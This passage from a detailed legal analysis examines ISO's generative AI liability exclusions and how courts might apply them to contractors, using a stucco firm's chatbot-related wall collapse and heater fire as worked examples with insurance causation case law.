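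CG 40 48 applies only to Coverage B, so the firm would lose cover for the brochure but keep it for the wall. Most contractors should much prefer this form, since bodily injury and property damage are the main reason they buy the policy. Two contractors with "the ISO AI exclusion" may therefore have lost very different amounts of cover.

### CG 35 08 and finished work

Rosanes describes the remaining form, CG 35 08, as the one that targets completed operations. But a contractor can't assume that its finished work still has full cover just because its policy doesn't include CG 35 08.

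ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the printed form of CG 35 08, amends only the "Products/Completed Operations Liability Coverage Part", which is separate insurance for businesses that want to cover their products or finished work without the rest of a CGL policy. An ordinary CGL policy doesn't contain this part and instead covers completed operations under Coverage A. CG 40 47 removes AI-related injury and damage from all of Coverage A, whether or not the job is finished. If the stucco firm has CG 40 47 on its policy, it has already lost the AI-related completed operations cover that CG 35 08 seems to remove.

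The error is easy to make because ISO prints "Commercial General Liability" at the top of CG 35 08 and names the coverage part only further down the page.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

All three forms share one definition of generative AI. Verisk based it on existing definitions from government sources and NAIC, according to Big "I".

ISO's definition starts with a "machine-based learning system or model". The word "learning" leaves out ordinary software, so a spreadsheet that multiplies the wall area by the wrong number falls outside the definition. A model is the trained program that produces the answers, while a system could be a whole product built around one. A contractor would therefore struggle to argue that it used only an estimating app and not the model inside it.

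The definition covers a system or model "that is trained on data". This phrase adds little, because nearly all machine learning models are trained on data, but it confirms that the definition does not cover software that follows hand-written rules.

The system or model must also have "the ability to create content or responses", so the definition depends on what the tool can do, however the contractor uses it. A firm that uses a chatbot only to sort delivery notes into folders is still using generative AI under this definition.

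"Responses" is the most troublesome word in the form, because almost any software responds to something. A thermostat that learns when a household gets up responds by turning on the heating, but nobody would call it generative AI. The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin on insurers' own use of AI describes generative AI more narrowly, as producing content that resembles existing content without directly copying it. ISO left out that comparison and added "responses". The form doesn't limit the word to a chatbot's answers, though that may be all ISO meant to include.

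The definition ends with examples, "including but not limited to text, images, audio, video or code", so a quantity, a price or a three-dimensional model of a building could count as "responses" without being on the list. A policyholder's lawyer might reply that the examples are all things a person could write, draw or record, and that "responses" should mean things of the same kind. That argument has some force, because ISO was defining *generative* AI and courts commonly read an unclear exclusion in the policyholder's favour. But there was still no leading case on the AI exclusions in July 2026, as Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal.

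### Five tools on a building site

Chatbots and image generators both meet every part of the definition. An image generator is more likely to lead to a claim under Coverage B, for example if it produces a brochure picture that copies another firm's advertisement. It could also lead to a claim under Coverage A if a crew followed a generated diagram that showed the fixings in the wrong place.

An estimating tool that contains a language model is harder to classify. Suppose the language model reads the drawings and lists the materials, and ordinary code works out the quantities. If the model misreads a drawing, the error is plainly in generative AI output. If the code has a bug, the contractor can argue that the injury came from bad arithmetic, and the insurer can answer that the whole product is one "system" with the ability to create content. ISO's wording doesn't settle whether to judge the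 product or the faulty component, and the contractor may not know that the product contains a language model.

Many route optimisers find the shortest path with a fixed mathematical procedure that isn't trained on data, so they fall outside the definition. Others learn from past traffic, and their lists of turns might well count as "content or responses", since the driver asked for a route and the software supplied one. Whether they do should seldom matter for a CGL policy, because most vehicle accidents belong under the auto policy. Verisk planned several new exclusions for commercial auto in 2026, such as one for human trafficking, but did not list one for generative AI.

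A defect-detecting camera is the strongest candidate for falling outside the exclusions. Its makers train it on photographs of cracks, and it labels the object in each new photograph as cracked or sound. That makes it regular AI under the usual distinction, which Big "I" also draws, between regular AI that processes data and makes decisions and generative AI that creates new content. An insurer could still argue that an exclusion applies because the label is a "response".

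The answer may also depend on which model the camera uses. A general model that can describe a photograph in words has the ability to create text, even if the contractor only uses it to flag cracks. The definition could therefore cover one camera but not another that does the same job.

Some construction lawyers read the form much more broadly. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* warns that it may be broad enough to bar claims "involving any aspect of AI". Its examples include a flawed AI-generated structural calculation and an invented building specification. Both are generated content and easily fit the definition, so they don't show that the exclusion applies to a simple crack detector. Contractors have reason to take the warning seriously as a prediction of what insurers might argue, but the word "generative" must leave some kinds of AI outside the exclusion.

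### What ISO left out

ISO set no minimum amount of AI use. Matt Levin, head of research at Trades Coverage, told Rosanes that a contractor could lose cover for a claim after using AI on only one task. One of Levin's examples is a takeoff, a count of the materials a job needs, measured from the drawings. Suppose an AI takeoff leaves out a third of the stucco firm's fixings, the crew spreads out the ones it has, and the wall comes down. The insurer would have a plausible case for refusing the claim, even though the AI did only a few minutes' work on a job of several weeks. A wrong price is less worrying, because it is hard to see how one would injure anybody. The injury still has to arise out of the AI, and it is for the courts to decide how close the connection must be.

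ISO also didn't specify whose AI counts. Its new assault or battery exclusion and its human trafficking exclusion, released at the same time, both use the phrase "committed by anyone", but the AI exclusion has neither "by anyone" nor "by the insured". An insurer would argue that an architect's chatbot therefore counts as much as the contractor's own. The contractor could answer that ISO knew how to write "anyone" and chose not to. The insurer probably has the better argument, since a court would have to read an extra limit into the form to protect the contractor.

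The exclusion can apply even when the AI is right, because ISO excluded injury arising out of the technology itself, not just injury from errors in its output. If a chatbot gives the right spacing and a worker misreads it, the insurer could still argue that the resulting injury arose out of the chatbot, though its case would be much weaker.

Finally, ISO's AI exclusions have no carve-back. They make no exception for minor uses, tools that a professional supervised, or work that someone checked, whereas ISO's stucco exclusions make one for some drainable systems. The broker Gallagher gives the example of an AI-assisted shop drawing (a detailed drawing that shows how to make or install part of a building) with an error that contributes to a structural failure. It warns that the insurer may argue that the exclusion applies even if the project's staff reviewed and approved the drawing.

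PropertyCasualty360's analysis of the forms describes the exclusions as clarifying that ISO's policies never contemplated generative AI, but it also concludes that adding one to a policy will generally reduce coverage, because no earlier wording specifically excluded the risk. That conclusion supports policyholders in the argument over silent AI, since an insurer that wanted to deny an AI-related claim under an old policy would have to explain why the new form was necessary.

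### Three forms or six?

Rosanes's August article counts six ISO forms but names only the three above. The other three remain unidentified.

The most likely place for them is ISO's umbrella insurance. In late July 2025, ISO told insurers that it was submitting new umbrella forms to the states, with a proposed start date of January 1, 2026, according to PropertyCasualty360's *circular tracker 7 28 2025* (2025), a list of ISO's notices. PropertyCasualty360's *circular tracker 8 5 2025* (2025) shows that about a week later ISO released final copies of umbrella endorsements with the same 01 26 edition date as CG 40 47. Verisk's review of 2025 also mentions generative AI endorsements filed that year for several lines of business. The three could be an umbrella version of CG 40 47, an umbrella version of CG 40 48 and one for excess policies, but this is a guess.

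The businessowners policy is not a good candidate because Verisk didn't expect to file its AI exclusion for that policy until the second half of 2026. Verisk's farm insurance exclusion was also still planned for 2026.

The Trades Coverage count includes businessowners filings up to July 31, 2026. CG 40 47 amends the CGL coverage part and doesn't fit a businessowners policy, so most of the businessowners records must come from exclusions that insurers wrote or adapted themselves, unless ISO filed a businessowners version in July and insurers adopted it within weeks. The 2,369 records in force are probably a mix of ISO's wording and others.

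ISO is also making a larger revision of its umbrella forms, with the edition date 06 26. Sugrim (2025) lists 28 jurisdictions for this revision, and where ISO has set a date, the changes start in April 2027. The revision is separate from the 01 26 endorsements, so a contractor's umbrella policy could have an AI exclusion before 2027.

### August 2025, January 2026 and October 2026

Trades Coverage found filings from August 2025 of forms dated January 2026. These dates are consistent because insurers had ISO's text almost five months before its proposed start date and could begin their own paperwork. ISO was submitting its general liability revision to the states by mid-July 2025, with a proposed start date of January 1, 2026, according to PropertyCasualty360's *circular tracker 7 17 2025* (2025). In early August, it gave insurers final copies of the endorsements. PropertyCasualty360's *circular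 tracker 8 7 2025* (2025) includes ISO's caution that it was not yet putting the filing into effect in any jurisdiction.

These dates support the January 2026 start given in Rosanes's September article over the earlier one implied in August.

The start date varied by state. The Texas Department of Insurance accepted ISO's companion rule for the new endorsements on October 30, 2025, two months ahead of the January date. In April 2026, some jurisdictions still had not approved the filing, and ISO had to plan separately for them as it prepared to change a different endorsement in the same filing, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026). The "01 26" at the end of a form's number identifies only the edition, so a contractor can't use it to determine when insurers in its state could start using the form.

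ISO has since revised its general liability forms again, for policies written on or after October 1, 2026, in 48 jurisdictions. PropertyCasualty360 lists one endorsement with the revision, which amends the definition of personal and advertising injury. The AI exclusions aren't on the list and appear to be unchanged, so a contractor checking a recent policy would still look for CG 40 47 01 26.

### Berkley's exclusion and other wordings

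Insurers don't have to use ISO's text, and they disagree about how broadly to exclude AI. Gale (2025) reported in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* that some insurers were considering exclusions for generative AI and others for AI in general.

W.R. Berkley's absolute exclusion applies to AI in general. It removes claims connected with "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". The law blog Policyholder Pulse quotes the start of Berkley's definition of AI, which covers "any machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives," infers something from its input. This follows the definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, under which the output can be a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The crack-detecting camera and a route optimiser that learns from traffic are both clearly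 AI on this definition, whether or not their outputs count as "responses".

Berkley's exclusion also names statements a company makes about AI, alleged breaches of AI laws, and demands from regulators to investigate AI risks. According to Insurance Journal, it extends to a policyholder's failure to notice that content came from someone else's AI. The errors and omissions policy of a contractor that designs as well as builds could include this last provision. If a consultant sent the contractor a chatbot's calculation as ordinary engineering work, the contractor might lose cover for failing to spot the source.

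Dubose and Van Houten are lawyers who help policyholders recover money from insurers. In *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026), they quote an exclusion that some unnamed insurers have introduced. It applies only to the use of generative AI "by the insured", but it excludes any claim "in any way involving" that use, and expressly excludes defence costs as well as damages.

| Wording | Trigger | Technology | Whose use counts | Policy lines |
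|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO's CG 40 47 | "arising out of" | Generative AI | Not specified | CGL |
| Berkley's absolute AI exclusion | "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" | Any AI | Anyone's | Directors and officers, errors and omissions, fiduciary |
| Wording in Dubose and Van Houten | "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" | Generative AI | The insured's | Not specified |

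The third wording refers to a "wrongful act", a term more typical of professional and management liability policies than of CGL, so it probably comes from one of those types of policy.

Suppose an architect asks a chatbot how to fix the stucco and gets a wrong answer, and the stucco firm builds the wall from the architect's drawings without using any AI itself. If the firm's policy would otherwise pay the claim, Berkley's wording would exclude it. ISO's probably would too, subject to the argument about "anyone". The wording that Dubose and Van Houten quote would leave the firm covered, because the firm never used generative AI.

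Suppose the firm itself asked a chatbot to correct the grammar in its work schedule, and the wall fell because of badly mixed stucco. Under ISO's form, the insurer would have to argue that the injury arose out of the chatbot, which seems hopeless. The wording "in any way involving" might give the insurer an arguable case.

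## When does a claim "arise out of" generative AI?

ISO's forms exclude injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI but don't specify how close the connection has to be. Many claims will be less clear-cut than those involving a chatbot's wrong spacing for the fixings or its grammar check of the work schedule.

No court appears to have ruled on an AI exclusion as of early December 2026. Saxe Doernberger & Vita's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* lists the breadth of the generative AI exclusion among the questions courts have yet to answer. Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that the first lawsuits over denied claims would probably involve errors and omissions or directors and officers policies. If so, the first ruling may concern wording like Berkley's, and a contractor with ISO's form might learn little from it. Until a court rules, lawyers have to argue from older exclusions that use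 the same words.

### The but-for test

In April 1991 someone assaulted Lynette Hunter in an apartment building that Creative Housing owned and managed. She sued the company for negligent supervision of the premises. Its liability policy excluded any claim "based on Assault and Battery", and the insurer asked a court to declare that it didn't have to defend the company or pay. The company argued that the claim was about its own negligence, which the policy covered.

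Judge Simons (1996), writing for New York's highest court in *Mount Vernon Fire Insurance v. Creative Housing Ltd*, rejected that argument. If Hunter would have no case without the assault, the exclusion applies. The landlord might be liable to her for negligence, but the policy's wording decides whether the insurer pays. The court also held that "based on" and "arising out of" mean the same thing in an exclusion and that neither is ambiguous.

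An insurer could use this reasoning against the stucco firm. Without the chatbot's answer, the crew would have used more fixings and the wall would have stood. The firm was careless not to check the answer, but that doesn't restore coverage, just as the landlord's carelessness didn't. The decision may also help the insurer if the chatbot was the architect's. Simons thought it "immaterial" under the but-for test who had committed the assault, although the policy in that case also addressed the point expressly.

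A New York contractor still has a good reply, because the test in Simons was whether a *cause of action* would exist but for the assault. Hunter had to prove the assault because it was what injured her. The owner of the crushed car can win without mentioning a chatbot, by showing that the fixings were too far apart and that a careful firm would have known better, however the firm chose the spacing. An insurer would rather ask whether the *accident* would have happened without the AI. The court didn't need to choose between these tests because both gave the same answer in Hunter's case.

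At least one New York trial judge seems to have asked the insurer's question, in a case described in Rivkin Radler's *New York Insurance Coverage Law Update*. A general contractor's project manager was walking to his car when he was allegedly injured by a grinder that an electrical subcontractor's employee was using on the same project. The subcontractor's policy excluded injuries to a contractor's employee "arising out of" the contractor's services, and the subcontractor pointed out that the project manager wasn't working at the time. The judge applied the exclusion anyway, because the accident would not have happened but for the contractor's work.

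Texas uses a similar test. A technician at a surgical centre stole fentanyl, an anaesthetic, and refilled the ampoules with saline, apparently using a dirty syringe. Patients who later received the drug tested positive for hepatitis C and sued the doctors. The doctors' general liability policy from Utica National excluded injury "due to" a professional service, and the insurer argued that nobody would have been infected without the doctors' injections.

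In 2004 the Supreme Court of Texas ruled against Utica, which another insurer, American Indemnity, had sued for a share of the settlement. The court held that "due to" requires a more direct link than "arising out of", which the same policy used in its pollution and vehicle exclusions and which requires only but-for causation. The decision should still help insurers that use CG 40 47, because ISO wrote it with "arising out of".

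Taken literally, the but-for test sets no limit on how remote the AI's role can be. If a chatbot wrote the letter that won the stucco firm the job, the claim would meet the test, because without the letter there would have been no wall to fall. Few judges would deny coverage on that basis, but they would need to add a limit to the test to explain why.

### When an accident has two causes

Wayne Partridge filed down the trigger mechanism of his .357 Magnum so that it would fire at a light touch. In July 1969 he was driving with two friends and shooting at jackrabbits from the window. When he drove off the road to chase a rabbit, the car hit a bump, and the gun went off and paralysed his friend Vanida Neilson.

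In *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Partridge*, Justice Tobriner (1973) held for a 4–2 majority of the Supreme Court of California that Partridge's homeowner's policy covered a shooting in a car, even though it excluded injuries "arising out of" the use of a motor vehicle. Partridge had filed his gun's trigger and driven off the road, and the policy covered the first mistake. That mistake was enough to make him liable whether or not he was in a car, so the excluded cause didn't cancel the coverage. The court later applied the same rule to environmental claims, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *New California Supreme Court Decision Reaffirms Concurrent Proximate Cause Rule*.

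Texas courts treat joint causes differently. If the covered cause and the excluded cause would each have produced the injury independently, the insurer pays. If they had to combine to produce it, the exclusion applies.

Suppose the chatbot's spacing was too wide and the crew also mixed the stucco badly. If courts treat the AI exclusion like the older ones, the likely results are:

| Why the wall fell | Texas | California |
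|---|---|---|
| The wide spacing alone | Exclusion applies | Exclusion applies |
| The spacing and the bad stucco together, neither enough alone | Exclusion applies | Insurer pays |
| Either the spacing or the bad stucco would have been enough | Insurer pays | Insurer pays |

The middle row matters most because building failures often have more than one cause. A contractor in California has a strong reason to look for a human mistake that contributed to the accident, while its insurer has a reason to attribute the accident entirely to the chatbot.

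Failing to check the chatbot's answer probably wouldn't count as the human mistake. The failure is dangerous only because the chatbot was wrong, so it is hard to call it an independent cause. Partridge's gun, by contrast, was dangerous wherever he carried it, and Tobriner noted that the policy would have covered an accidental shot while Partridge was walking down the street.

### Who has to prove what

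The contractor has to prove that the claim falls within the policy's basic coverage, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. The California Supreme Court's *MacKinnon v. Truck Ins. Exch.* (2003) states this rule, and Texas law also puts the burden of proving an exclusion on the insurer. If a wall collapses, the contractor can easily prove basic coverage, and the insurer then has to prove the connection to generative AI.

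The burden of proof can shift back to the policyholder if the exclusion has an exception, called a carve-back. In *Aydin Corp. v. First State Ins. Co* (Justice Brown, 1998), the court required the policyholder to prove that the exception for "sudden and accidental" releases in an old pollution exclusion applied. ISO's AI forms have no exceptions, so this would matter only to a contractor whose insurer had agreed to add one, for example for work that an engineer had checked.

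Courts also interpret unclear wording against the insurer. In California an exclusion must be "conspicuous, plain and clear". In Texas a court must accept the policyholder's reading of an exclusion if it is reasonable, even when the insurer's reading seems better. An insurer probably can't avoid this rule by arguing that ISO wrote the form. The Texas court applied the rule to Utica even though Utica's exclusion came from a state insurance board form.

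Partridge's auto policy covered injuries "arising out of" the use of his car, in almost the same words that his homeowner's policy used to exclude them. Tobriner explained that California courts read such words broadly when they grant coverage and narrowly when they remove it. An insurer relying on an AI exclusion may cite broad definitions of "arising out of" from cases about what a policy covers, but in California those cases are a poor guide to an exclusion.

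These rules help only if the wording is ambiguous. As Simons observed, a provision isn't ambiguous merely because the two sides read it differently.

The duty to defend is wider than the duty to pay. In Illinois, for example, an insurer must defend a lawsuit if the facts alleged fall even potentially within the policy's coverage. The duty to pay can depend on what the parties later prove. Utica owed its share of the defence costs because the patients had alleged at least one kind of negligence that its policy covered. The Texas court left open whether Utica also owed any of the roughly $1 million settlement.

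The duty to defend could protect many contractors at first. The owner of the crushed car probably doesn't know that the stucco firm used a chatbot, so the complaint would allege only that the firm used too few fixings. Even an owner who knows has a reason not to mention the chatbot, because doing so could deprive the firm of the insurance money that would pay the claim. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* calls this kind of uncertainty "classification risk", meaning that coverage can depend on how the plaintiff describes the claim.

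Careful drafting of a complaint may not keep a claim outside an AI exclusion. Law360's *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* discusses lawsuits over features that Meta designed to keep people using its social media platforms. The plaintiffs accused Meta of negligence, but the court relied on the facts they alleged, which described deliberate business decisions, and found no accident for the insurers to cover. The case didn't involve an AI exclusion, but if other courts take the same approach, a complaint that describes the chatbot's role in detail could trigger the exclusion whatever the plaintiff calls the claim.

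An insurer that is unsure about coverage will often defend the contractor while reserving the right to refuse payment later. It may also stop defending partway through. In *MacKinnon*, which began with the death of a tenant, the insurer hired a lawyer for the landlord, then about seven months later told the landlord it would withdraw. He had to hire his own lawyer and settled the suit over the death for $10,000.

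### How each side would argue

An insurer would rely on the endorsement's wording. ISO used a phrase that courts in several states had already interpreted broadly, defined the technology and made no exception for minor uses. The endorsement is a separate page on a single subject, so it is hard to call it hidden. The insurer would argue that if the wall would have stood without the chatbot's answer, the damage arose out of generative AI in the ordinary sense of the words, and that a court holding otherwise would be rewriting the contract.

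The contractor would reply that a falling wall is a construction accident. It would say that it used too few fixings, a mistake builders made long before generative AI, and that it bought the policy to cover such mistakes. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* predicts that insurers will use broad readings to deny traditional claims that involve only incidental AI use. It advises policyholders to insist that exclusions be clear and that courts read them narrowly.

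The contractor can also argue that a literal reading would leave too little coverage. Fehling, Levine and Bundschuh, in *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, cite statistics that 50–75% of companies use AI in at least one process, and think an even larger share probably use it without knowing. If email, estimating and drawing software all contain a language model, hardly any building job will be free of generative AI. A policy that excluded every job that used AI would cover very little, though the customer might still be paying for a full CGL policy.

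This argument is weaker against ISO's wording than it first appears, because a contractor can use AI on a job without the AI causing an injury there. Suppose a contractor uses generative AI on 90 of its 100 jobs, but the AI supplies a dangerous measurement on only two. A but-for test would exclude only the accidents that those two measurements caused.

The argument is much stronger against exclusions for claims "in any way involving" generative AI, since an insurer could try to apply those to all 90 jobs. Policyholder Pulse names Hamilton Insurance Group as one insurer that has used this wording. Dubose and Van Houten warn that it is easy to imagine AI being "involved" somewhere in the chain of events.

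The argument against ISO's form should get stronger over time. If AI eventually produces most drawings and calculations, most design errors will be AI errors. Even under the but-for test, the form would exclude a large part of the coverage contractors buy the policy for.

### What courts did with the pollution exclusion

The closest precedent is the pollution exclusion in CGL policies. Insurers added it in 1970 and replaced it with a broader version in 1985, after years of litigation over an exception for "sudden and accidental" releases. The 1985 version excludes injury from the release of "pollutants", a term that includes any "irritant or contaminant". Nearly any substance irritates someone in a large enough dose, so a literal reading could exclude coverage for an allergic reaction to chlorine in a swimming pool.

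In September 1990, a furnace in an Illinois office building leaked carbon monoxide and made several people who worked there ill. The insurer argued that its pollution exclusion applied because carbon monoxide was a gaseous irritant or contaminant and federal law regulated it as a pollutant. In *American States Insurance Co. v. Koloms* (1997), Justice McMorrow limited the exclusion to "traditional environmental pollution" and ruled that the insurer had to defend the building's owners. The exclusion's history showed that insurers had written it to avoid the huge costs of environmental lawsuits, which had nothing to do with a broken furnace. Justice Heiple dissented, complaining that if any principle came from the ruling, "it is that words have no meaning".

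The California case involved Jennifer Denzin, who asked her landlord to deal with yellow jacket wasps at her apartment building. A pest control company sprayed the building several times, and her parents claimed that the pesticide killed her. The California Supreme Court held that the exclusion did not apply, because an ordinary person wouldn't call spraying for wasps pollution. The court searched ten years of news for "discharge" used as a verb with "pesticide", and only two of the 246 results described normal spraying.

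Other states read the clause literally. Florida's supreme court applied the exclusion to people accidentally sprayed with insecticide, so two large states reached opposite results on fairly similar facts. The California Supreme Court listed ten decisions by other state supreme courts that read the exclusion narrowly and five, including one from Texas, that read it literally. Pennsylvania appeared on both lists. A Texas contractor with an AI exclusion could therefore face a court that reads "arising out of" broadly and has a record of enforcing broad exclusions as written.

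Courts that narrowed the exclusion still enforce it. A California appeals court later applied it to a furniture-stripping business that released a toxic solvent into a public sewer and seriously injured a worker there.

In January 2026, in *Griffith Foods International, Inc. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company*, the Illinois Supreme Court applied an earlier version of the pollution exclusion to a plant that had allegedly emitted ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, for more than 35 years. The plant had a state permit for the emissions, but the policy had no exception for permitted pollution, and the court refused to add one. A lawyer for policyholders, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Insurers Score Decisive Win in Illinois on Pollution Exclusion*, said the court had "missed the boat" on the exclusion's purpose. An insurer could use the same reasoning against a contractor who argued that an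 engineer had approved the AI's work, since ISO's generative AI form has no exception for that either.

The Illinois Supreme Court also noted that businesses can generally buy separate pollution insurance. An insurer would have a harder time making the same argument about AI while contractors can't buy separate AI coverage as an admitted product.

The pollution cases show that many courts will refuse to apply a broad exclusion literally, but they help contractors less than they seem to. The courts mostly narrowed the meaning of "pollutants" and of words such as "discharge", so they didn't need to narrow "arising out of". New York's highest court, for example, refused to apply a pollution exclusion to a tenant's lead poisoning four years after it had read "arising out of" broadly in Hunter's case. If courts read "generative AI" narrowly in a similar way, the definition might not cover crack-detecting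 cameras, but that would be little help to a firm that plainly used a chatbot.

Courts could also confine the pollution exclusion to a recognisable core, environmental contamination. It's harder to find one for AI. ISO wrote CG 40 48 for Coverage B alone, so the broader CG 40 47 must exclude at least some injuries and property damage as well. A contractor might still argue that ISO was worried about harmful content, such as defamation or copied advertisements, but would have to persuade a court that the excluded injuries and damage don't include ordinary building accidents. The form has no wording that makes that distinction.

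The precedent suggests that a quick answer is unlikely. The Illinois decision came 12 years after insurers introduced the 1985 wording, and the California decision came 18 years after. States still disagreed after both rulings.

### Proving what the chatbot did

Even if a court reads the exclusion in the insurer's favour, the insurer still has to prove the facts. Under a but-for test, it would have to show that someone used a tool that meets the definition, that the tool's output reached the job, and that the accident wouldn't have happened without it.

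The contractor has most of the useful evidence. Its chat history may show the question, the answer and the date, and its emails and drawings may show how a number got from the chatbot to the site. The company that runs the AI tool may also have logs. The insurer starts with none of this, but it can ask the contractor to cooperate with its investigation and can demand records if the dispute goes to court.

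It is hard to tell from a drawing whether "24 inches" came from a chatbot, a manual or a foreman. Asking the chatbot again may not settle the matter, because it can give different answers to the same question and its developer may have replaced the model. The source is even harder to trace in completed operations claims. If the firm built the wall in 2024 and it falls in 2027, the chat may no longer exist and the foreman may work for someone else.

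Proving that the accident wouldn't have happened without AI may be harder still, because it requires evidence about what the firm would have done instead. Suppose the manufacturer's instructions give 16 inches and the chatbot gave 24. If the firm used 16 on all its earlier walls, the insurer has a good case that the wall would have stood without the chatbot. If the firm had often used 24 before it tried a chatbot, the wall might have fallen anyway.

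Fenwick lists the opacity of AI systems among the reasons insurers give for pulling back from AI risks. That opacity could hurt the insurer in a dispute over an exclusion, because the insurer must prove that the exclusion applies. If nobody can show where the spacing came from, the exclusion should fail and the insurer should pay. But if a contractor deletes its chats after an accident to get that result, a court may punish it for destroying evidence or let a jury assume that the missing records would have helped the insurer.

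## What could a contractor lose, and what can it do about it?

An AI exclusion affects a contractor only if someone used AI on the job, and the surveys differ widely on how common that is.

### How contractors use AI

ServiceTitan (2026), which sells software to contractors, announced in March that 38% of commercial contractors reported measurable business impact from AI, up from 17% in 2025. The research firm Thrive Analytics polled more than 1,000 owners, executives and managers for the survey.

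The 38% is not the share of contractors that use AI. A foreman who asks a chatbot one question a week uses AI, and an exclusion could apply to that question, but the firm's owner would hardly notice an effect on the business. The survey's figures for specific tasks (24% for cost estimating and budgeting, 22% for bid management) come closer to measuring use. It is unclear from the announcement whether they are shares of all contractors or only of those using AI, and ServiceTitan gives no assurance that the data are accurate. In its separate survey of 1,000 residential contractors, ServiceTitan (2026) found that only about 25% were using AI.

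The figures in Dodge Construction Network's *AI for Contractors* look much lower. Dodge surveyed 162 general contractors and 73 trade contractors online in September and October 2025, with support from the construction software company CMiC. It asked people who manage projects about 13 kinds of AI tool already on the market. On average, 5% said their company used each kind. Automated takeoff tools were the most common, at 12%, although 46% knew they existed. AI was more popular for office work. More than half of the managers who knew of tools for reviewing contract risk or writing proposals said their companies used them.

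More than 5% of contractors may use AI, because the 5% figure is an average across tools and different firms may use different ones. Every company in Dodge's sample had annual revenue of at least $25 million, so we can learn little from it about small firms. Managers also don't always know how their staff use AI. Erin Roberts, who leads the accounting firm EY's engineering and construction practice, told Dodge that many construction companies have individuals who have downloaded ChatGPT and "are just doing stuff".

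How contractors use AI matters more than how many use it, because some uses, such as reviewing a contract or writing a proposal, rarely hurt anyone. None of the published figures separate generative AI from other kinds of AI or count accidents, so they can't show how many claims the exclusions would affect.

### One estimate, one takeoff, one design decision

How realistic the warning in Rosanes's August article about a single AI-made estimate is depends on what the estimate got wrong.

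A bid that is too low causes a financial loss, which CGL policies never covered. It might still lead to an accident if the firm used cheaper materials to recover the money. But someone would have made a separate decision to use them, so an insurer that blamed the estimate would have a much weaker case.

A takeoff is more dangerous because the crew may build with its quantities, as with the stucco firm's missing fixings. Trades Coverage's third example, a design decision, could easily cause a collapse, but it illustrates the exclusion's effect poorly because a contractor's liability policies may already exclude design. The 2007 edition of ISO's umbrella form, reprinted in PropertyCasualty360's *ISO Coverage Form* (2011), excludes injury due to professional services, including engineering. A contractor that let a chatbot choose a beam's size might have no umbrella cover for a collapse even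 without an AI exclusion.

A contractor most clearly risks losing coverage for the ordinary instructions a crew follows, such as a quantity, a spacing or an order of work. Cohen Seglias gives a faulty project schedule as one example. Someone could be injured if the schedule had the crew remove the supports before the concrete hardened.

### A $1.4 million fire

Suppose the stucco firm is working in January. Fresh stucco mustn't freeze, so the crew hangs plastic sheeting over the scaffold and puts propane heaters inside. The foreman asks a chatbot how far the heaters should be from the sheeting. The distance it gives is too short, and the sheeting catches fire. The fire does $1.1 million of damage to the shop next door and burns a customer, whose claim is worth $300,000. Defending the firm costs another $150,000.

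The firm has a CGL policy with a $1 million limit per occurrence and a $2 million umbrella. The CGL policy has no deductible. The umbrella has a self-insured retention of $10,000, which the firm pays first on a claim the CGL policy doesn't cover. In this example, everyone accepts that the fire arose out of the chatbot's answer.

| Policy with the AI exclusion | CGL insurer pays | Umbrella or excess insurer pays | Firm pays |
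|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1,150,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| CGL only, and the umbrella pays everything above the retention | $0 | $1,540,000 | $10,000 |
| CGL only, and the umbrella pays only above $1 million | $0 | $400,000 | $1,150,000 |
| CGL only, and the upper policy adopts the CGL policy's exclusions | $0 | $0 | $1,550,000 |
| Umbrella only | $1,150,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Both | $0 | $0 | $1,550,000 |

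If neither policy has an exclusion, the CGL insurer pays its $1 million limit plus the defence costs, and the umbrella insurer pays the rest. If both policies have exclusions, the firm pays everything. If only the CGL policy has CG 40 47, the firm could owe from $10,000 to $1.55 million, depending on the umbrella policy's wording, which may not mention AI.

The $10,000 result comes from ISO's umbrella form. Under it, the insurer defends the customer and pays above the retention when the policy beneath it "does not provide coverage". An umbrella without an AI exclusion could therefore pay for nearly the whole fire loss.

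A contractor shouldn't count on this. *Commercial Umbrella Policy*, from the insurance reference publisher IRMI, warns that many insurers write their own umbrella forms and that insurers generally don't "drop down" to cover exposures they know the lower policy doesn't cover. An insurer may instead add an endorsement that makes the customer pay a set amount first, usually equal to the limit missing from the lower policy. The stucco firm would then owe the first $1 million and, under the table's assumptions, would also have to pay its own lawyers.

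The firm could end up with the same result if it doesn't tell the umbrella insurer about the new exclusion. ISO's form requires the customer to report any change in the scope of the lower policy. If the customer fails to maintain that policy, the umbrella applies as if the lower policy were still in full effect, so here it would pay only above $1 million. Whether accepting one new exclusion counts as failing to maintain a policy is arguable.

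An excess policy is worse for the firm. Under the ISO form reprinted in PropertyCasualty360's *Commercial Excess Liability Coverage Form* (2013), the underlying policy's exclusions generally apply to the excess policy too. InsuranceXDate notes that this form has no self-insured retention and doesn't drop down. CG 40 47 on the CGL policy would therefore remove both layers of cover for the fire, even if the excess policy had no AI endorsement. The policy's title may not show which kind the firm has, because some insurers call an umbrella policy "excess" and others call an excess policy "umbrella".

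Defence costs add more uncertainty. According to IRMI, some umbrella insurers have no duty to defend, and others keep only a right to take part in the defence. Under a policy like that, the $10,000 in the table would become $160,000.

The two insurers might disagree about the chatbot. The CGL insurer would want to show that the fire arose out of AI. The umbrella insurer could save $1.14 million by showing that it didn't, because the CGL insurer would then owe the first $1 million and the defence costs. A few courts have held that an umbrella insurer didn't have to step in when a lower insurer wrongly refused to defend, because the refusal didn't mean that the lower policy provided no coverage. The stucco firm could have to pay its own lawyers while the insurers argued over which of them should have paid.

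### Who pays if the insurers don't

The firm owes the money first, but it may not have enough. Suppose it is a company with $350,000 in assets. After it pays its lawyers, $200,000 is left for claims of $1.4 million. If the claimants share that in proportion to their claims, the burned customer gets about $43,000 of a $300,000 claim, and the firm probably closes.

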